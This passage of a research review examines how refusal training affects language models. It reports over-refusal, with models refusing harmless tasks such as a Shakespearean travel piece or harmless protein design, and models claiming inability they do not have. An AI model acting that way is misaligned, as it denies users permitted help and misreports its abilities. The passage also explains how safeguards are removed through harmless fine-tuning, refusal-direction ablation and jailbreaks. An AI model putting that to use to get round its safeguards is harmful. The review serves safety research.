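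Yuan and colleagues show how easily a prompt's wording can change the guess. They asked o3, in technical terms, for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. It worked through the calculation and supplied a list of parts. They then asked for the same information in a prompt that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". o3's reasoning classed this request as help with an explosive device, and it refused in a single sentence. Its ability to do the calculation can't have changed between the two prompts, so the refusal reflects how o3 interpreted the second one.

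GPT-5 declined to give currents, battery types or wire lengths in response to the technical prompt. It referred the user to fireworks standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers. This could help someone running a licensed display without giving a bomb-maker the specifications.

OpenAI trains this behaviour in two stages. For supervised fine-tuning, researchers add the relevant specification to a prompt and ask a reasoning model to consult it before answering. Another model judges the answers and discards unsafe ones. The researchers then train the new model on the original prompt without the specification, together with the reasoning and the answer, so it must learn to recall the rules without seeing them.

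The examples teach the model three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly. For restricted subjects, it gives general guidance without operational detail, which is a safe-completion in the strict sense. If it can't safely give even partial help, it refuses, briefly explains why, and suggests an alternative.

In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores an answer's safety and another scores its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The final reward for answer *i* is the product of the two:

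*r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if the answer fully follows the specification, 0 if it severely violates the specification, and between 0 and 1 for minor violations. An answer can get a high *h*ᵢ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering something useful instead. The table applies the formula to four possible answers to a dual-use question, using invented scores.

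| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full operational instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Overview with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Overview without risky details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, a response with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets very little. If OpenAI averaged the two scores instead, the full instructions would get 0.50 and the bare refusal 0.55, so training would only slightly favor the refusal.

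OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit wrongdoing. Under the old policy, models refused prompts that resembled requests for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, refusal depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions. The user's intent still matters, so if a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to provide even general information that it would give someone else.

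### How well safe-completions worked

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completions in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained one version of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini with each method, keeping the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The second comparison involves real products, but they differ in many ways besides safety training, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method.

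The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and each model answered each prompt four times. An automated grader scored every answer for safety and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on harmless and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was more helpful than o3, and safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

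The large gain on malicious prompts comes partly from how the researchers defined helpfulness. Their scale gives a hard refusal the lowest score, so a model that adds a safety warning or an alternative will almost automatically score higher. The controlled model did slightly worse on safety for malicious requests about illicit activity, though the researchers think most of these extra failures were less severe.

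Outside reviewers provided a check on the automated scores. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written which answer. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%. They also rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%.

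Yuan and colleagues also tested 620 prompts related to biological risk. In the controlled experiment, the two models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. The grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Safe-completion training therefore seems to make answers more useful and the remaining mistakes less serious, although other differences between the two products may explain some of the gap in harmfulness.

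### Why a partial answer can look like ignorance

Safe-completions make it harder to judge a model's ability from its answers. A bare refusal is recognisable, but a general overview of a technical subject looks much like what a model with only general knowledge of it would write.

The two reward models score only the prompt and the final answer, not the chain of thought. A model can therefore work out a detailed solution in its reasoning, omit the details from its answer and still receive the highest score. In the fireworks example, GPT-5's reasoning included an instruction not to provide specific numbers. An earlier model, o3, had produced a full calculation from the same prompt, so it is unlikely that GPT-5 omitted the numbers because it didn't know how to calculate them, though this doesn't prove it would have calculated them correctly.

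A careful reader can sometimes tell whether a model is withholding details or lacks the knowledge to give them. GPT-5 told the user that it was withholding detailed instructions, and OpenAI's reward favours refusals that are open about their reasons. But models don't always make the omission so clear, and a vague answer alone doesn't show that the model could give a detailed one, because it may lack the knowledge.

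Partial answers are common in some fields. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on prompts about protein design. Nearly 16% of all responses addressed the task but left out substantive parts and included explicit caveats. These responses would count as help if a test counted only outright refusals, and might be mistaken for lack of skill if it graded technical completeness.

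Users can also mistake caution for sabotage. In November 2026, Anthropic denied that it had trained Claude to sabotage people's work and attributed some of the reports to overcaution (Levytam, 2026, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*). The suspicion was understandable, since Anthropic also said it had removed undisclosed research safeguards from the original Claude Fable 5 in June.

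### "Cannot" and "should not"

The distinction between inability and prohibition doesn't fully solve this problem, because models learn to express both in training. The "cannot" family that von Recum and colleagues describe also covers more than a lack of skill. It includes refusals when a request makes no sense, when a question is about events after the training data ends, when the answer is unknown to anyone or is an obscure fact missing from the data, and when the user asks for help with a program but forgot to attach it.

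Developers have good reason to train models to admit inability, because otherwise the models often make up answers and state them confidently. *Refusal Tokens* generated about 2,000 refusals on time-sensitive questions and a similar number of contrast examples that the model should answer. Von Recum and colleagues describe earlier work that looked for gaps between a model's knowledge and its training data, then trained the model to decline questions in those gaps. The habit carried over to other tasks. This is mostly welcome, but if the habit spreads too far, a model may claim inability when it could have answered.

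A model may also refuse a task on safety grounds when it couldn't have done the task anyway. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B has about half a billion weights, a third as many as the GPT-2 model that OpenAI held back in 2019, and it declines harmful requests in much the same words as a large chatbot. A developer can train a tiny model and a very strong one on the same 10,000 refusals, and both will learn to refuse, so Qwen's refusal to plan a chemical attack isn't evidence that it could plan one.

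### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal is some of the best evidence that refusals depend on a model's training rather than on the danger of the request. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes failures by SafeLM, a research model whose developers built safety into its pretraining. In one case, SafeLM refused to write about a holiday in the style of Shakespeare, saying it was "not appropriate to use a Shakespearean style for a trip to Japan". The task requires no dangerous ability, so the refusal could not have been meant to hide one.

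Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The problem has shrunk on older test sets. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on public test sets and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, so they no longer do much to distinguish models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models gave substantially fewer default refusals than their predecessors. The newer models are also generally more capable, so if refusing more were a sign of greater ability, default refusals should have increased.

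*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts. In one example, Llama-3-8B said it couldn't create a website with "debatable content". Airavata, a Hindi-language model, refused the most harmless prompts but still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. Across all 21 models, over-refusal had almost no correlation with harmful compliance (r = −0.032). The sample is too small to rule out a modest relationship, but there is no sign that refusing more makes a model reliably safer.

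Over-refusal partly returns when requests are spoken. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept audio and found average over-refusal rates as high as 66.20%, for Gemini-2.5. A model's rate also changed with the system prompt, the instructions a developer or business gives it before the user begins.

Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on biology using 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set posed the same kind of task, but the first concerned a harmless human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Each model received the same instructions and answered each prompt five times. The table shows the refusal rates for six of the models.

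| Model | Harmless protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or strictly controlled organism |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

These figures are not good evidence that Kimi is much better at biology than Gemini. GPT-5.5 even refused more often for harmless human proteins than for proteins from dangerous pathogens. The Claude figures need separate treatment because nearly all of its refusals came with the same policy reason, and Weidener and colleagues attribute the pattern to Anthropic's whole service, which may include filters around the model.

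One pair of results better fits the opposite view, that a higher refusal rate can reflect greater capability. On harmless proteins, GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini only 4.3%. OpenAI may have trained or filtered the stronger model more strictly because of what it could do. But we can't confirm that without knowing OpenAI's reasons, and the comparison across companies shows that refusal rates reveal little about capability when the developer's reasons are unknown.

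Changing the system prompt is a cleaner test because the weights stay the same. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on five models, using a smaller set of questions. The two Claude models' results varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while the other three models' results varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A few sentences of instructions can't have added or removed those models' knowledge of biology.

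Developers can also change how often a model refuses by adjusting the reward used in training. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores answers to harmless prompts by averaging the ratings of two models, one that favours useful answers and one that checks whether the answer is a refusal. The paper also includes a five-step scale of refusal severity, from a direct answer to a shutdown in which the model refuses safe related requests as well, lectures the user or ends the conversation. A change in the reward may move a model far along that scale without teaching it anything new about the subject.

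### Refusals before any safety training

Some models refuse requests before they have had any refusal training. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three base models on 200 harmful requests. Qwen refused 97.5% of them, LLaMA 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%. Later training raised all three rates. Base models also refuse tasks that need no special skill. In *MLLMEraser* (2025), for example, the Qwen2-VL-7B base model declines to write a fake product review.

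This seems odd if a base model only learns to predict text. The most likely explanation for recent models is that developers now address safety during pretraining, by filtering the data or adding examples of safe behaviour. *Beyond Safe Data* tested a version of this by training models on text that included reflections on safety. Even before fine-tuning, attacks on these models succeeded 2.92% or 1.01% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 9.89% for an ordinary base model.

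Base models may learn some refusals from chatbot conversations posted online, but this can't explain all of them, because Meta's LLaMA 1, which learned from text written before ChatGPT appeared, also declines about half of harmful requests. When it refuses, it often writes that it doesn't understand or can't help. People were writing "sorry, I can't help with that" online long before chatbots did, and a model predicting how a helpful assistant would respond to a criminal may reasonably predict a refusal.

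*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that refusals depend on associations in the training text. The researchers fixed the first few words of a base model's reply and let the model continue. When the opening was apologetic, the model refused both harmful and harmless requests, including a question about stopping a computer program. Other openings made it more selective or more compliant. The researchers also compared the model's internal activity with its activity on training documents, and found that the apologetic opening moved it closer to the activity produced by examples of refusals.

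The weights were the same throughout, so the openings changed what the model was likely to do without changing what it could do. Wang and colleagues base this distinction mainly on mathematics experiments, where a suitable opening raised a base model's score to roughly the level that reinforcement learning achieves. In both cases, a model's usual behaviour was a poor guide to what it could do. A base model's refusal is also weak evidence of a developer's intentions, since it may come from old forum posts that nobody chose to teach refusal.

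### What the model has to recognise

When a trained model writes a refusal itself, it has placed the request in a category that its training marked for refusal. That takes some ability, since o3 in the fireworks example had to recognise that a pyrogen is a pyrotechnic material and connect it with a rule about weapons. But recognising a dangerous subject is much easier than mastering it. A customs officer can stop a shipment because the chemical is on a banned list, without knowing how to make it.

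The model may also misclassify a request. SafeLM refused to design an advertisement for diapers because it wouldn't help with anything about children's products. Its training had presumably marked some requests involving children as dangerous, and SafeLM misclassified the diaper request as one of them. The refusal doesn't show whether it could have designed a good advertisement.

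## What refusal training changes inside a model

Most of the evidence suggests that refusal training suppresses a model's abilities rather than removing them, although it changes the model's weights and so could in principle destroy the knowledge behind an answer. Some of this evidence comes from studies of the internal activity behind refusals. The rest comes from experiments in which models stopped refusing after further training on harmless material.

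### Refusal in a model's internal activity

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. These change with every request, though the weights stay the same. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction is a particular combination of the numbers. If the activations for refused and answered requests differ mainly along one direction, refusal may depend on a small part of the model's activity.

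*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made the best-known claim of this kind. It found that weakening one direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. They assembled eleven sets of prompts, each with a different reason for refusal, such as hate speech, missing information or tasks beyond the model's abilities, and found a direction for each set. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Google's Gemma 2, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6. Safety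 refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals about ability or missing information.

When Joad and colleagues weakened the direction for safety refusals, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. This suggests that safety refusals and other refusals depend partly on different internal activity. The researchers also found a core of internal features common to all the kinds of refusal. Some of these features looked like signs of harm in one set of prompts and signs of inability in another.

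One of their experiments shows how a model can falsely claim that it can't do a task. The researchers strengthened Gemma 2's direction for tasks beyond its abilities and gave it 100 harmless prompts, half of which it had previously answered. It refused 97, including at least 47 that it had answered before. Refusals produced this way tended to stress that the task was impossible.

Models also seem to represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the refusal. *Minionese* describes experiments in which a jailbreak stopped the refusal but the model's internal representation of harm remained. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed the open model OLMo-3 through training and found a similar separation. The model learned to distinguish moral content during pretraining and kept that ability through later training, while its refusal pattern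 formed mostly after pretraining.

It is still unclear how much of refusal is new at that stage. Reblitz-Richardson found only a weak precursor in the base model, but Joad and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that later training amplifies something already there. The second account is probably at least partly right, since some base models refuse before any safety training.

The pattern tends to persist, whatever its origin. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) compared several training methods across four model families, and all but one of the methods preserved the function of the original refusal direction. The exception amplified refusal activity during training, and changing the direction afterward had less effect. Developers may therefore be able to make refusal depend less on one narrow pattern.

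Refusal training can also teach a model to refuse requests that contain harmless wording from the harmful training examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains over-refusal this way.

These experiments track only signs of harm and signs of refusal, so none of them directly shows that a model has kept a dangerous skill. More generally, Barez and colleagues urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from finding information inside a network.

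### Losing refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Businesses often fine-tune a model on their own material, such as customer questions or code. This can help test whether refusal training erases knowledge or only suppresses it. If the knowledge behind an answer had been erased, fine-tuning on unrelated material shouldn't bring the answer back.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models trained to refuse harmful requests. The models at first gave unsafe answers to almost none of the harmful requests, but after the researchers fine-tuned them on just 100 harmless examples, they gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7%. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. A hundred harmless examples can hardly have taught the models what they needed for the unsafe answers, so they must have used something they had already learned. The comparison with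 science is inexact because the study measured refusal and science knowledge in separately trained versions of a model.

Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to a failure of routing. In their account, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, including knowledge of harmful subjects, and refusal training connects those subjects to a refusal. They measured how sensitive each layer was to small changes in its weights. After the harmless fine-tuning, sensitivity in part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science answers. The signal for refusing still grew as the model processed a harmful request, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger.

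This account also predicts that refusals should be easy to restore, and a few safety examples did restore them. Starting the model's reply with a fixed, refusal-style phrase also cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50%, without changing any weights. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern: after fine-tuning on harmless data, models that accept audio refused less but could still detect harm.

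Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how consistently fine-tuning weakens refusals. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets with the safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. Compliance rose substantially in every case, but with the same model, data and settings, it could be 73% or 82% depending on the seed.

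Fine-tuning Llama on its own answers to the same questions raised compliance much less. Further training therefore doesn't always weaken refusals equally, and the unfamiliar content or style of the new answers seems to matter most.

Other experiments found smaller effects or improvements in safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Safety generally worsened at first, then recovered as training continued. Fine-tuning on school mathematics reduced Qwen-4B's rate of harmful answers from 27.0% to 8.5%.

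The same training raised the share of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B only slightly, from 5.1% to 6.9%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety with the same model and mathematics dataset, though training on harmful data caused a larger one. Differences in training settings and tests may explain the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that their mathematics-trained Llama looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

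Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore remove many refusals, but it doesn't always. People who download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can undo its trained safeguards at low cost.

### A small network that hides one attribute

A particular skill is hard to trace through the billions of weights in a language model. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a network small enough to trace. They trained it to stop reporting one attribute, B, while still reporting the others, including A.

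The network receives 16 numbers, one for each attribute. An attribute is absent nine times in ten, which the network receives as a zero, and otherwise has a size between 0.2 and 1. An encoder compresses the 16 numbers into four, and a decoder tries to rebuild all 16 from those four. Since there are more attributes than hidden numbers, the attributes have to share space. In the clearest version, the researchers put A and B at opposite ends of one axis. Their combined contribution to the hidden numbers is then

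*e* × (*B* − *A*)

where *A* and *B* are the sizes of the two attributes and *e* is the direction that B adds to the hidden numbers. If other attributes are absent, the decoder's score for B is

*z* = *q* × (*B* − *A*) + *b*

Here *q* measures how strongly B raises its own score, and *b* is the bias, a constant the decoder adds for every input. The network outputs the score if it is positive and zero otherwise.

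After the network had learned to report all the attributes, the researchers penalised it for reporting B. They froze the encoder, so only the decoder's weights and biases could change. In many networks this pushed B's score below zero for almost every input. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, where *q* is 0.8, the suppressed bias is −1.0 and the restored bias is −0.1.

| Input | Score before bias | Score with suppressed bias | Output with suppressed bias | Output with restored bias |
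|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither A nor B | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B at 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| B at 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| A at 0.5 | −0.4 | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the suppressed bias, the output is zero for every input, as it might be if the network had never learned B. But the scores below zero still rank the inputs correctly. Restoring the bias adds 0.9 to every score, which raises the inputs containing B above zero and leaves the others at or below it.

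The researchers measured the chance that a network would give a higher output to a random input with B than to one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5. Across 100 networks with A and B on the same axis, the average was 0.505 after suppression and 0.815 once the researchers restored B's original bias. The recovery was only partial, as the networks detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B when the threshold was set for about 1% false alarms.

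Suppressing B had no effect on the error for A. Deleting B's direction from the hidden numbers more than doubled the error for A, from 0.0203 to 0.0457, because A used the same axis. Removing an attribute can therefore damage another that shares its representation, even when suppressing it does not.

A higher output doesn't by itself show recovery. The researchers also tried ignoring the minus sign on B's score. In the table, this would make B's output 0.6 when the input is B at 0.5, but 1.4 when the input is A at 0.5, so the output for B would be higher when only A was present. All 100 networks had this error when the researchers compared inputs containing only A with inputs containing only B.

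Restoring the bias could recover B because freezing the encoder had preserved the shared representation. When the researchers let the encoder learn as fast as the decoder, B's contribution to the hidden numbers shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias left detection at 0.501. Training only the other 15 outputs had nearly the same effect. Training shrank B's contribution because it interfered with those outputs and added to the network's error.

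Even then, some information about B remained. A more flexible detector, trained on the hidden numbers, scored 0.931 before suppression and 0.722 after it. Adding modest random noise to the hidden numbers lowered the second score to 0.502. When a model's output shows no sign of B, the hidden numbers can therefore still contain a strong or faint signal of it.

Suppression can also occur when there is no ability to hide. If the network had never learned B, and *q* were zero, restoring the bias would raise every output equally without detecting anything. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models behave like their network, and refusal training in a language model can change many layers at once. The toy model shows how suppression can work, but it can't be used to measure how much ability remains in a particular chatbot.

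### The cost to ordinary abilities

Safety training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks, so it isn't always pure suppression. Researchers call this cost the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop:

safety tax = max(0, score before − score after)

*Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training significantly reduced reasoning models' accuracy on three benchmarks. Training on direct refusals restored more safety than training on SafeChain, a dataset whose safe answers include reasoning, but it also reduced accuracy more. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes work that found a better balance between safety and accuracy by using safety examples with shorter reasoning. It also describes an approach that freezes the weights most important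 for reasoning.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured a related tradeoff between preserving a model's safety and teaching it a new task. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with SafeLoRA, which limits changes that conflict with earlier safety training. For each model, the table compares the most accurate version from ordinary fine-tuning with the least harmful version from SafeLoRA. All figures are percentages.

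| Model and task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, SafeLoRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-8B, school mathematics | 68.5 | 49.7 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Llama-8B, science | 74.1 | 67.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen-4B, school mathematics | 72.8 | 78.1 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-8B, science | 77.7 | 67.8 | 5.7 | 6.6 |

Llama-8B lost almost 19 points of accuracy in mathematics, while Qwen-4B became both more accurate and safer. Qwen-8B got worse on both measures in science. Most of Llama-8B's loss comes from choosing the safest version. The most accurate SafeLoRA version scored 67.8% with 3.2% harmful answers, which is nearly as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning and less than half as harmful.

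These losses don't suggest that safety training removes dangerous skills in particular, since nobody was trying to make the models worse at school mathematics. Some of the drop may not be a loss of ability. A model trained on short refusals might learn to reason less, and better elicitation might recover part of its score. But where the loss is real, the less restricted version would be somewhat better at ordinary work as well as more likely to help with harmful work.

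### Compliance is not competence

A model that no longer refuses requests may still give useless answers. Fraser and colleagues asked one of their fine-tuned Llama models for insults to use at a family dinner, and it replied with a vague prediction about the economy. The automated judge counted this as fulfilling the request. A separate tool that rates offensiveness from 0 to 1 gave the Llama model's reply 0.04, compared with 0.90 for the fine-tuned Mistral model's reply to the same prompt.

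Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a more extreme case. After they fine-tuned Qwen-4B on multiple-choice science questions, it often answered safety prompts with a single letter too. The judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter gives no instructions for causing harm. The recorded rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% before fine-tuning to 48.7% for the version that was best at the science questions, but the researchers consider the judge unreliable in this setting.

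The 85.7% that Guo and colleagues report also counts answers that a judge considered unsafe, whether or not their instructions would work. Some developers deliberately train refusals away to find out what a model can do without them. To measure this, testers have to grade the quality of the model's answers as well as count them.

The models in these experiments are also small by current standards. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion weights or more, which might organise refusal differently. The one commercial model that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, complied with fewer harmful requests afterwards. They fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own service, which appeared to add safety measures, so the result doesn't show that the model's refusals were harder to remove. OpenAI also flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because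 of questions in the safety test.

If larger models work in broadly the same way, refusal training leaves most of a model's earlier ability intact. The model may have had little ability to begin with, as with the half-billion-parameter Qwen model. But when a developer has measured strong hacking skills in a model, it is reasonable to assume that those skills remain after the model learns to refuse hacking requests.

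## Removing an ability or keeping it from being learned

Refusal training seems to leave most abilities in the weights, so a developer who wants to remove an ability needs another method. The two main options are making a finished model unlearn particular knowledge and filtering the relevant material out of the training data. Unlearning costs far less, but tests often show that the knowledge is still there. Filtering has worked better for facts about biology. In 2026 several developers also tried to reduce their models' hacking ability before release. Only one published a before-and-after comparison, and it had removed only a small part of the ability.

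### What counts as removal

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, define unlearning as successful if the resulting model behaves like one trained from scratch on the same data without the "forget set", the part to be removed.

Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The definition therefore compares the whole range of models that unlearning could produce with the whole range that retraining could produce. An exact match is rarely possible for a large model, so researchers usually accept an approximate one. A common version, borrowed from the mathematics of privacy, requires for any outcome that

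*P*(unlearned) ≤ *e*^*ε* × *P*(retrained) + *δ*

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. Here *ε* and *δ* are small numbers that set how close the match must be. Suppose *ε* is 0.1, *δ* is zero and a retrained model would answer some question correctly 20% of the time. The unlearned model must then answer it correctly between about 18.1% and 22.1% of the time.

Removing too much is as much a failure as removing too little. If *F* is a newspaper article and other articles in the training data report the same events, a model retrained without *F* will still know about them, and so should the unlearned model. A model that refuses every question about the events fails the test, even though it discloses less than the retrained one.

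The definition can also require a model to lose a general skill it learned from the data. Yoon, Jun and No imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. The model might stop reproducing the solutions but keep the general skill it gained from them. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack that skill, the unlearned model has to lose it too.

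This definition tests whether the influence of particular documents is gone, but people usually ask whether the model still has a dangerous ability. A model could pass the test perfectly and still be dangerous, because it learned the same thing from the rest of its training data. To remove an ability in this way, the developer has to put everything the ability depends on into *F*. That is easy for the biography of an invented author, a common test case, and very hard for a broad skill.

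### How unlearning methods work

Most unlearning methods train the model on two goals at once. In symbols, they minimise

*L*(forget) + *α* × *L*(retain)

The first term is high when the model still produces the unwanted material, the second is high when the model gets worse at everything else, and *α* sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in how they define the first term.

Some unlearning methods lower the probability of particular outputs. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so each step makes the original text less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the original answers as examples of what not to write. Neither method has a built-in way to stop when the model matches one retrained without the forget set. Unlearning can therefore go too far, leaving a model that gives nonsense where a retrained model might still partly guess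 the answer.

Other methods disrupt the model's internal activity. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations for unwanted subjects away from their usual values. Circuit breaking adds small sets of new weights at several layers and trains them until harmful text produces activations at right angles to the original ones. The model then becomes unreliable on those subjects, but its confusion differs from the ignorance of a model that had never read about them.

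Knowledge editing replaces one answer with another. If a developer edits a model to name Lyon as the capital of France, the model has learned something false, so it doesn't resemble a model that never read about France.

Yoon, Jun and No also exclude refusals from the definition, including training a model to reply "I don't know". One such method, LUNAR, redirects the activations for unwanted questions towards the region where the model says it can't answer. The model then convincingly claims ignorance, though it may still contain the answer. Filters and rules applied while the model is running fit the definition even less, because they don't change the weights.

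These methods can still be useful. Yoon, Jun and No accept that a reliable refusal may be enough if a company only needs its product to stop disclosing someone's address. They also accept that nobody will retrain a frontier model just to check an unlearning method, so they suggest substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or a saved copy from before the model saw *F*. They object when researchers claim to have removed information but only test whether the model withholds it. This objection is fair, and it matters most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can search for the information that remains.

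### Why silence is poor evidence

A model that fails a question after unlearning can often answer it when the question is reworded, translated into another language or combined with a jailbreak. Even quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, can bring answers back, though people usually use it only to save memory and make the model cheaper to run.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how a model can keep information that its output doesn't reveal. A language model's last layer, the decoder, converts the activations (hidden numbers) from earlier layers into a score for each possible next word, then turns the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they stay the same if the same amount is added to every score.

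Suppose an event in 1990 moves the hidden numbers in one direction, and an event in 2005 moves them further in the same direction. If the decoder raises every score equally in response, the output reveals nothing about the year, even though the hidden numbers still contain it. The bias in the previous section's toy network hid an attribute in a similar way.

The result consists of two bounds. The first is a minimum for the information in the hidden numbers:

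*I*(*S*; *R*) ≥ ½ log(1 + *N*(*μ*) / *τ*²)

The second is a maximum for the information in the output:

*I*(*S*; *Z* | *C*) ≤ *ε*² × Var(*μ*)

*S* is the sensitive fact, *R* the hidden numbers, *Z* the next word and *C* the text so far. *I* is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For each possible fact, *μ* is the average position along the chosen direction. *N*(*μ*) measures how widely those averages spread, and equals their variance, Var(*μ*), if they follow a normal distribution. *τ*² is the variance of the random noise along the same direction. In these bounds, *ε* measures how unequally the decoder's scores respond to movement in that direction.

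The hidden numbers hold more information when different facts lie farther apart relative to the noise, and the output reveals less as the decoder responds more similarly to different facts. With invented values of 9 for the variance of *μ*, 1 for *τ*² and 0.01 for *ε*, the hidden numbers contain at least 1.15 nats of information (about 1.7 bits), while the output reveals at most 0.0009 nats.

The proof assumes normally distributed noise that is independent of both the text and the fact. It shows only that information can stay hidden in a model this way. If an unlearning method moved all the facts to the same position, *N*(*μ*) would fall to zero, and so would the guaranteed minimum. The output looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the hidden numbers to tell them apart.

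### Reading the hidden layers

Reisizadeh and colleagues did this with probes, small decoders trained to write answers directly from a model's hidden numbers at each layer. They trained each probe on 80% of the questions in a forget set and tested it on the rest. In one example, after unlearning with NPO, a model gave 2004 as the year of a party described in the news, but a probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005.

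The pattern also appeared on sets of invented biographies, news articles and hazardous biology, which makes it less likely that the one recovered year was a lucky guess. On the biology questions, models unlearned with three of the methods scored nearly zero in their ordinary answers, but the probes still recovered substantial content. RMU had looked robust in earlier work that used a simpler probe, which only selected among multiple-choice answers. A probe that generated free text recovered much more from models unlearned with RMU.

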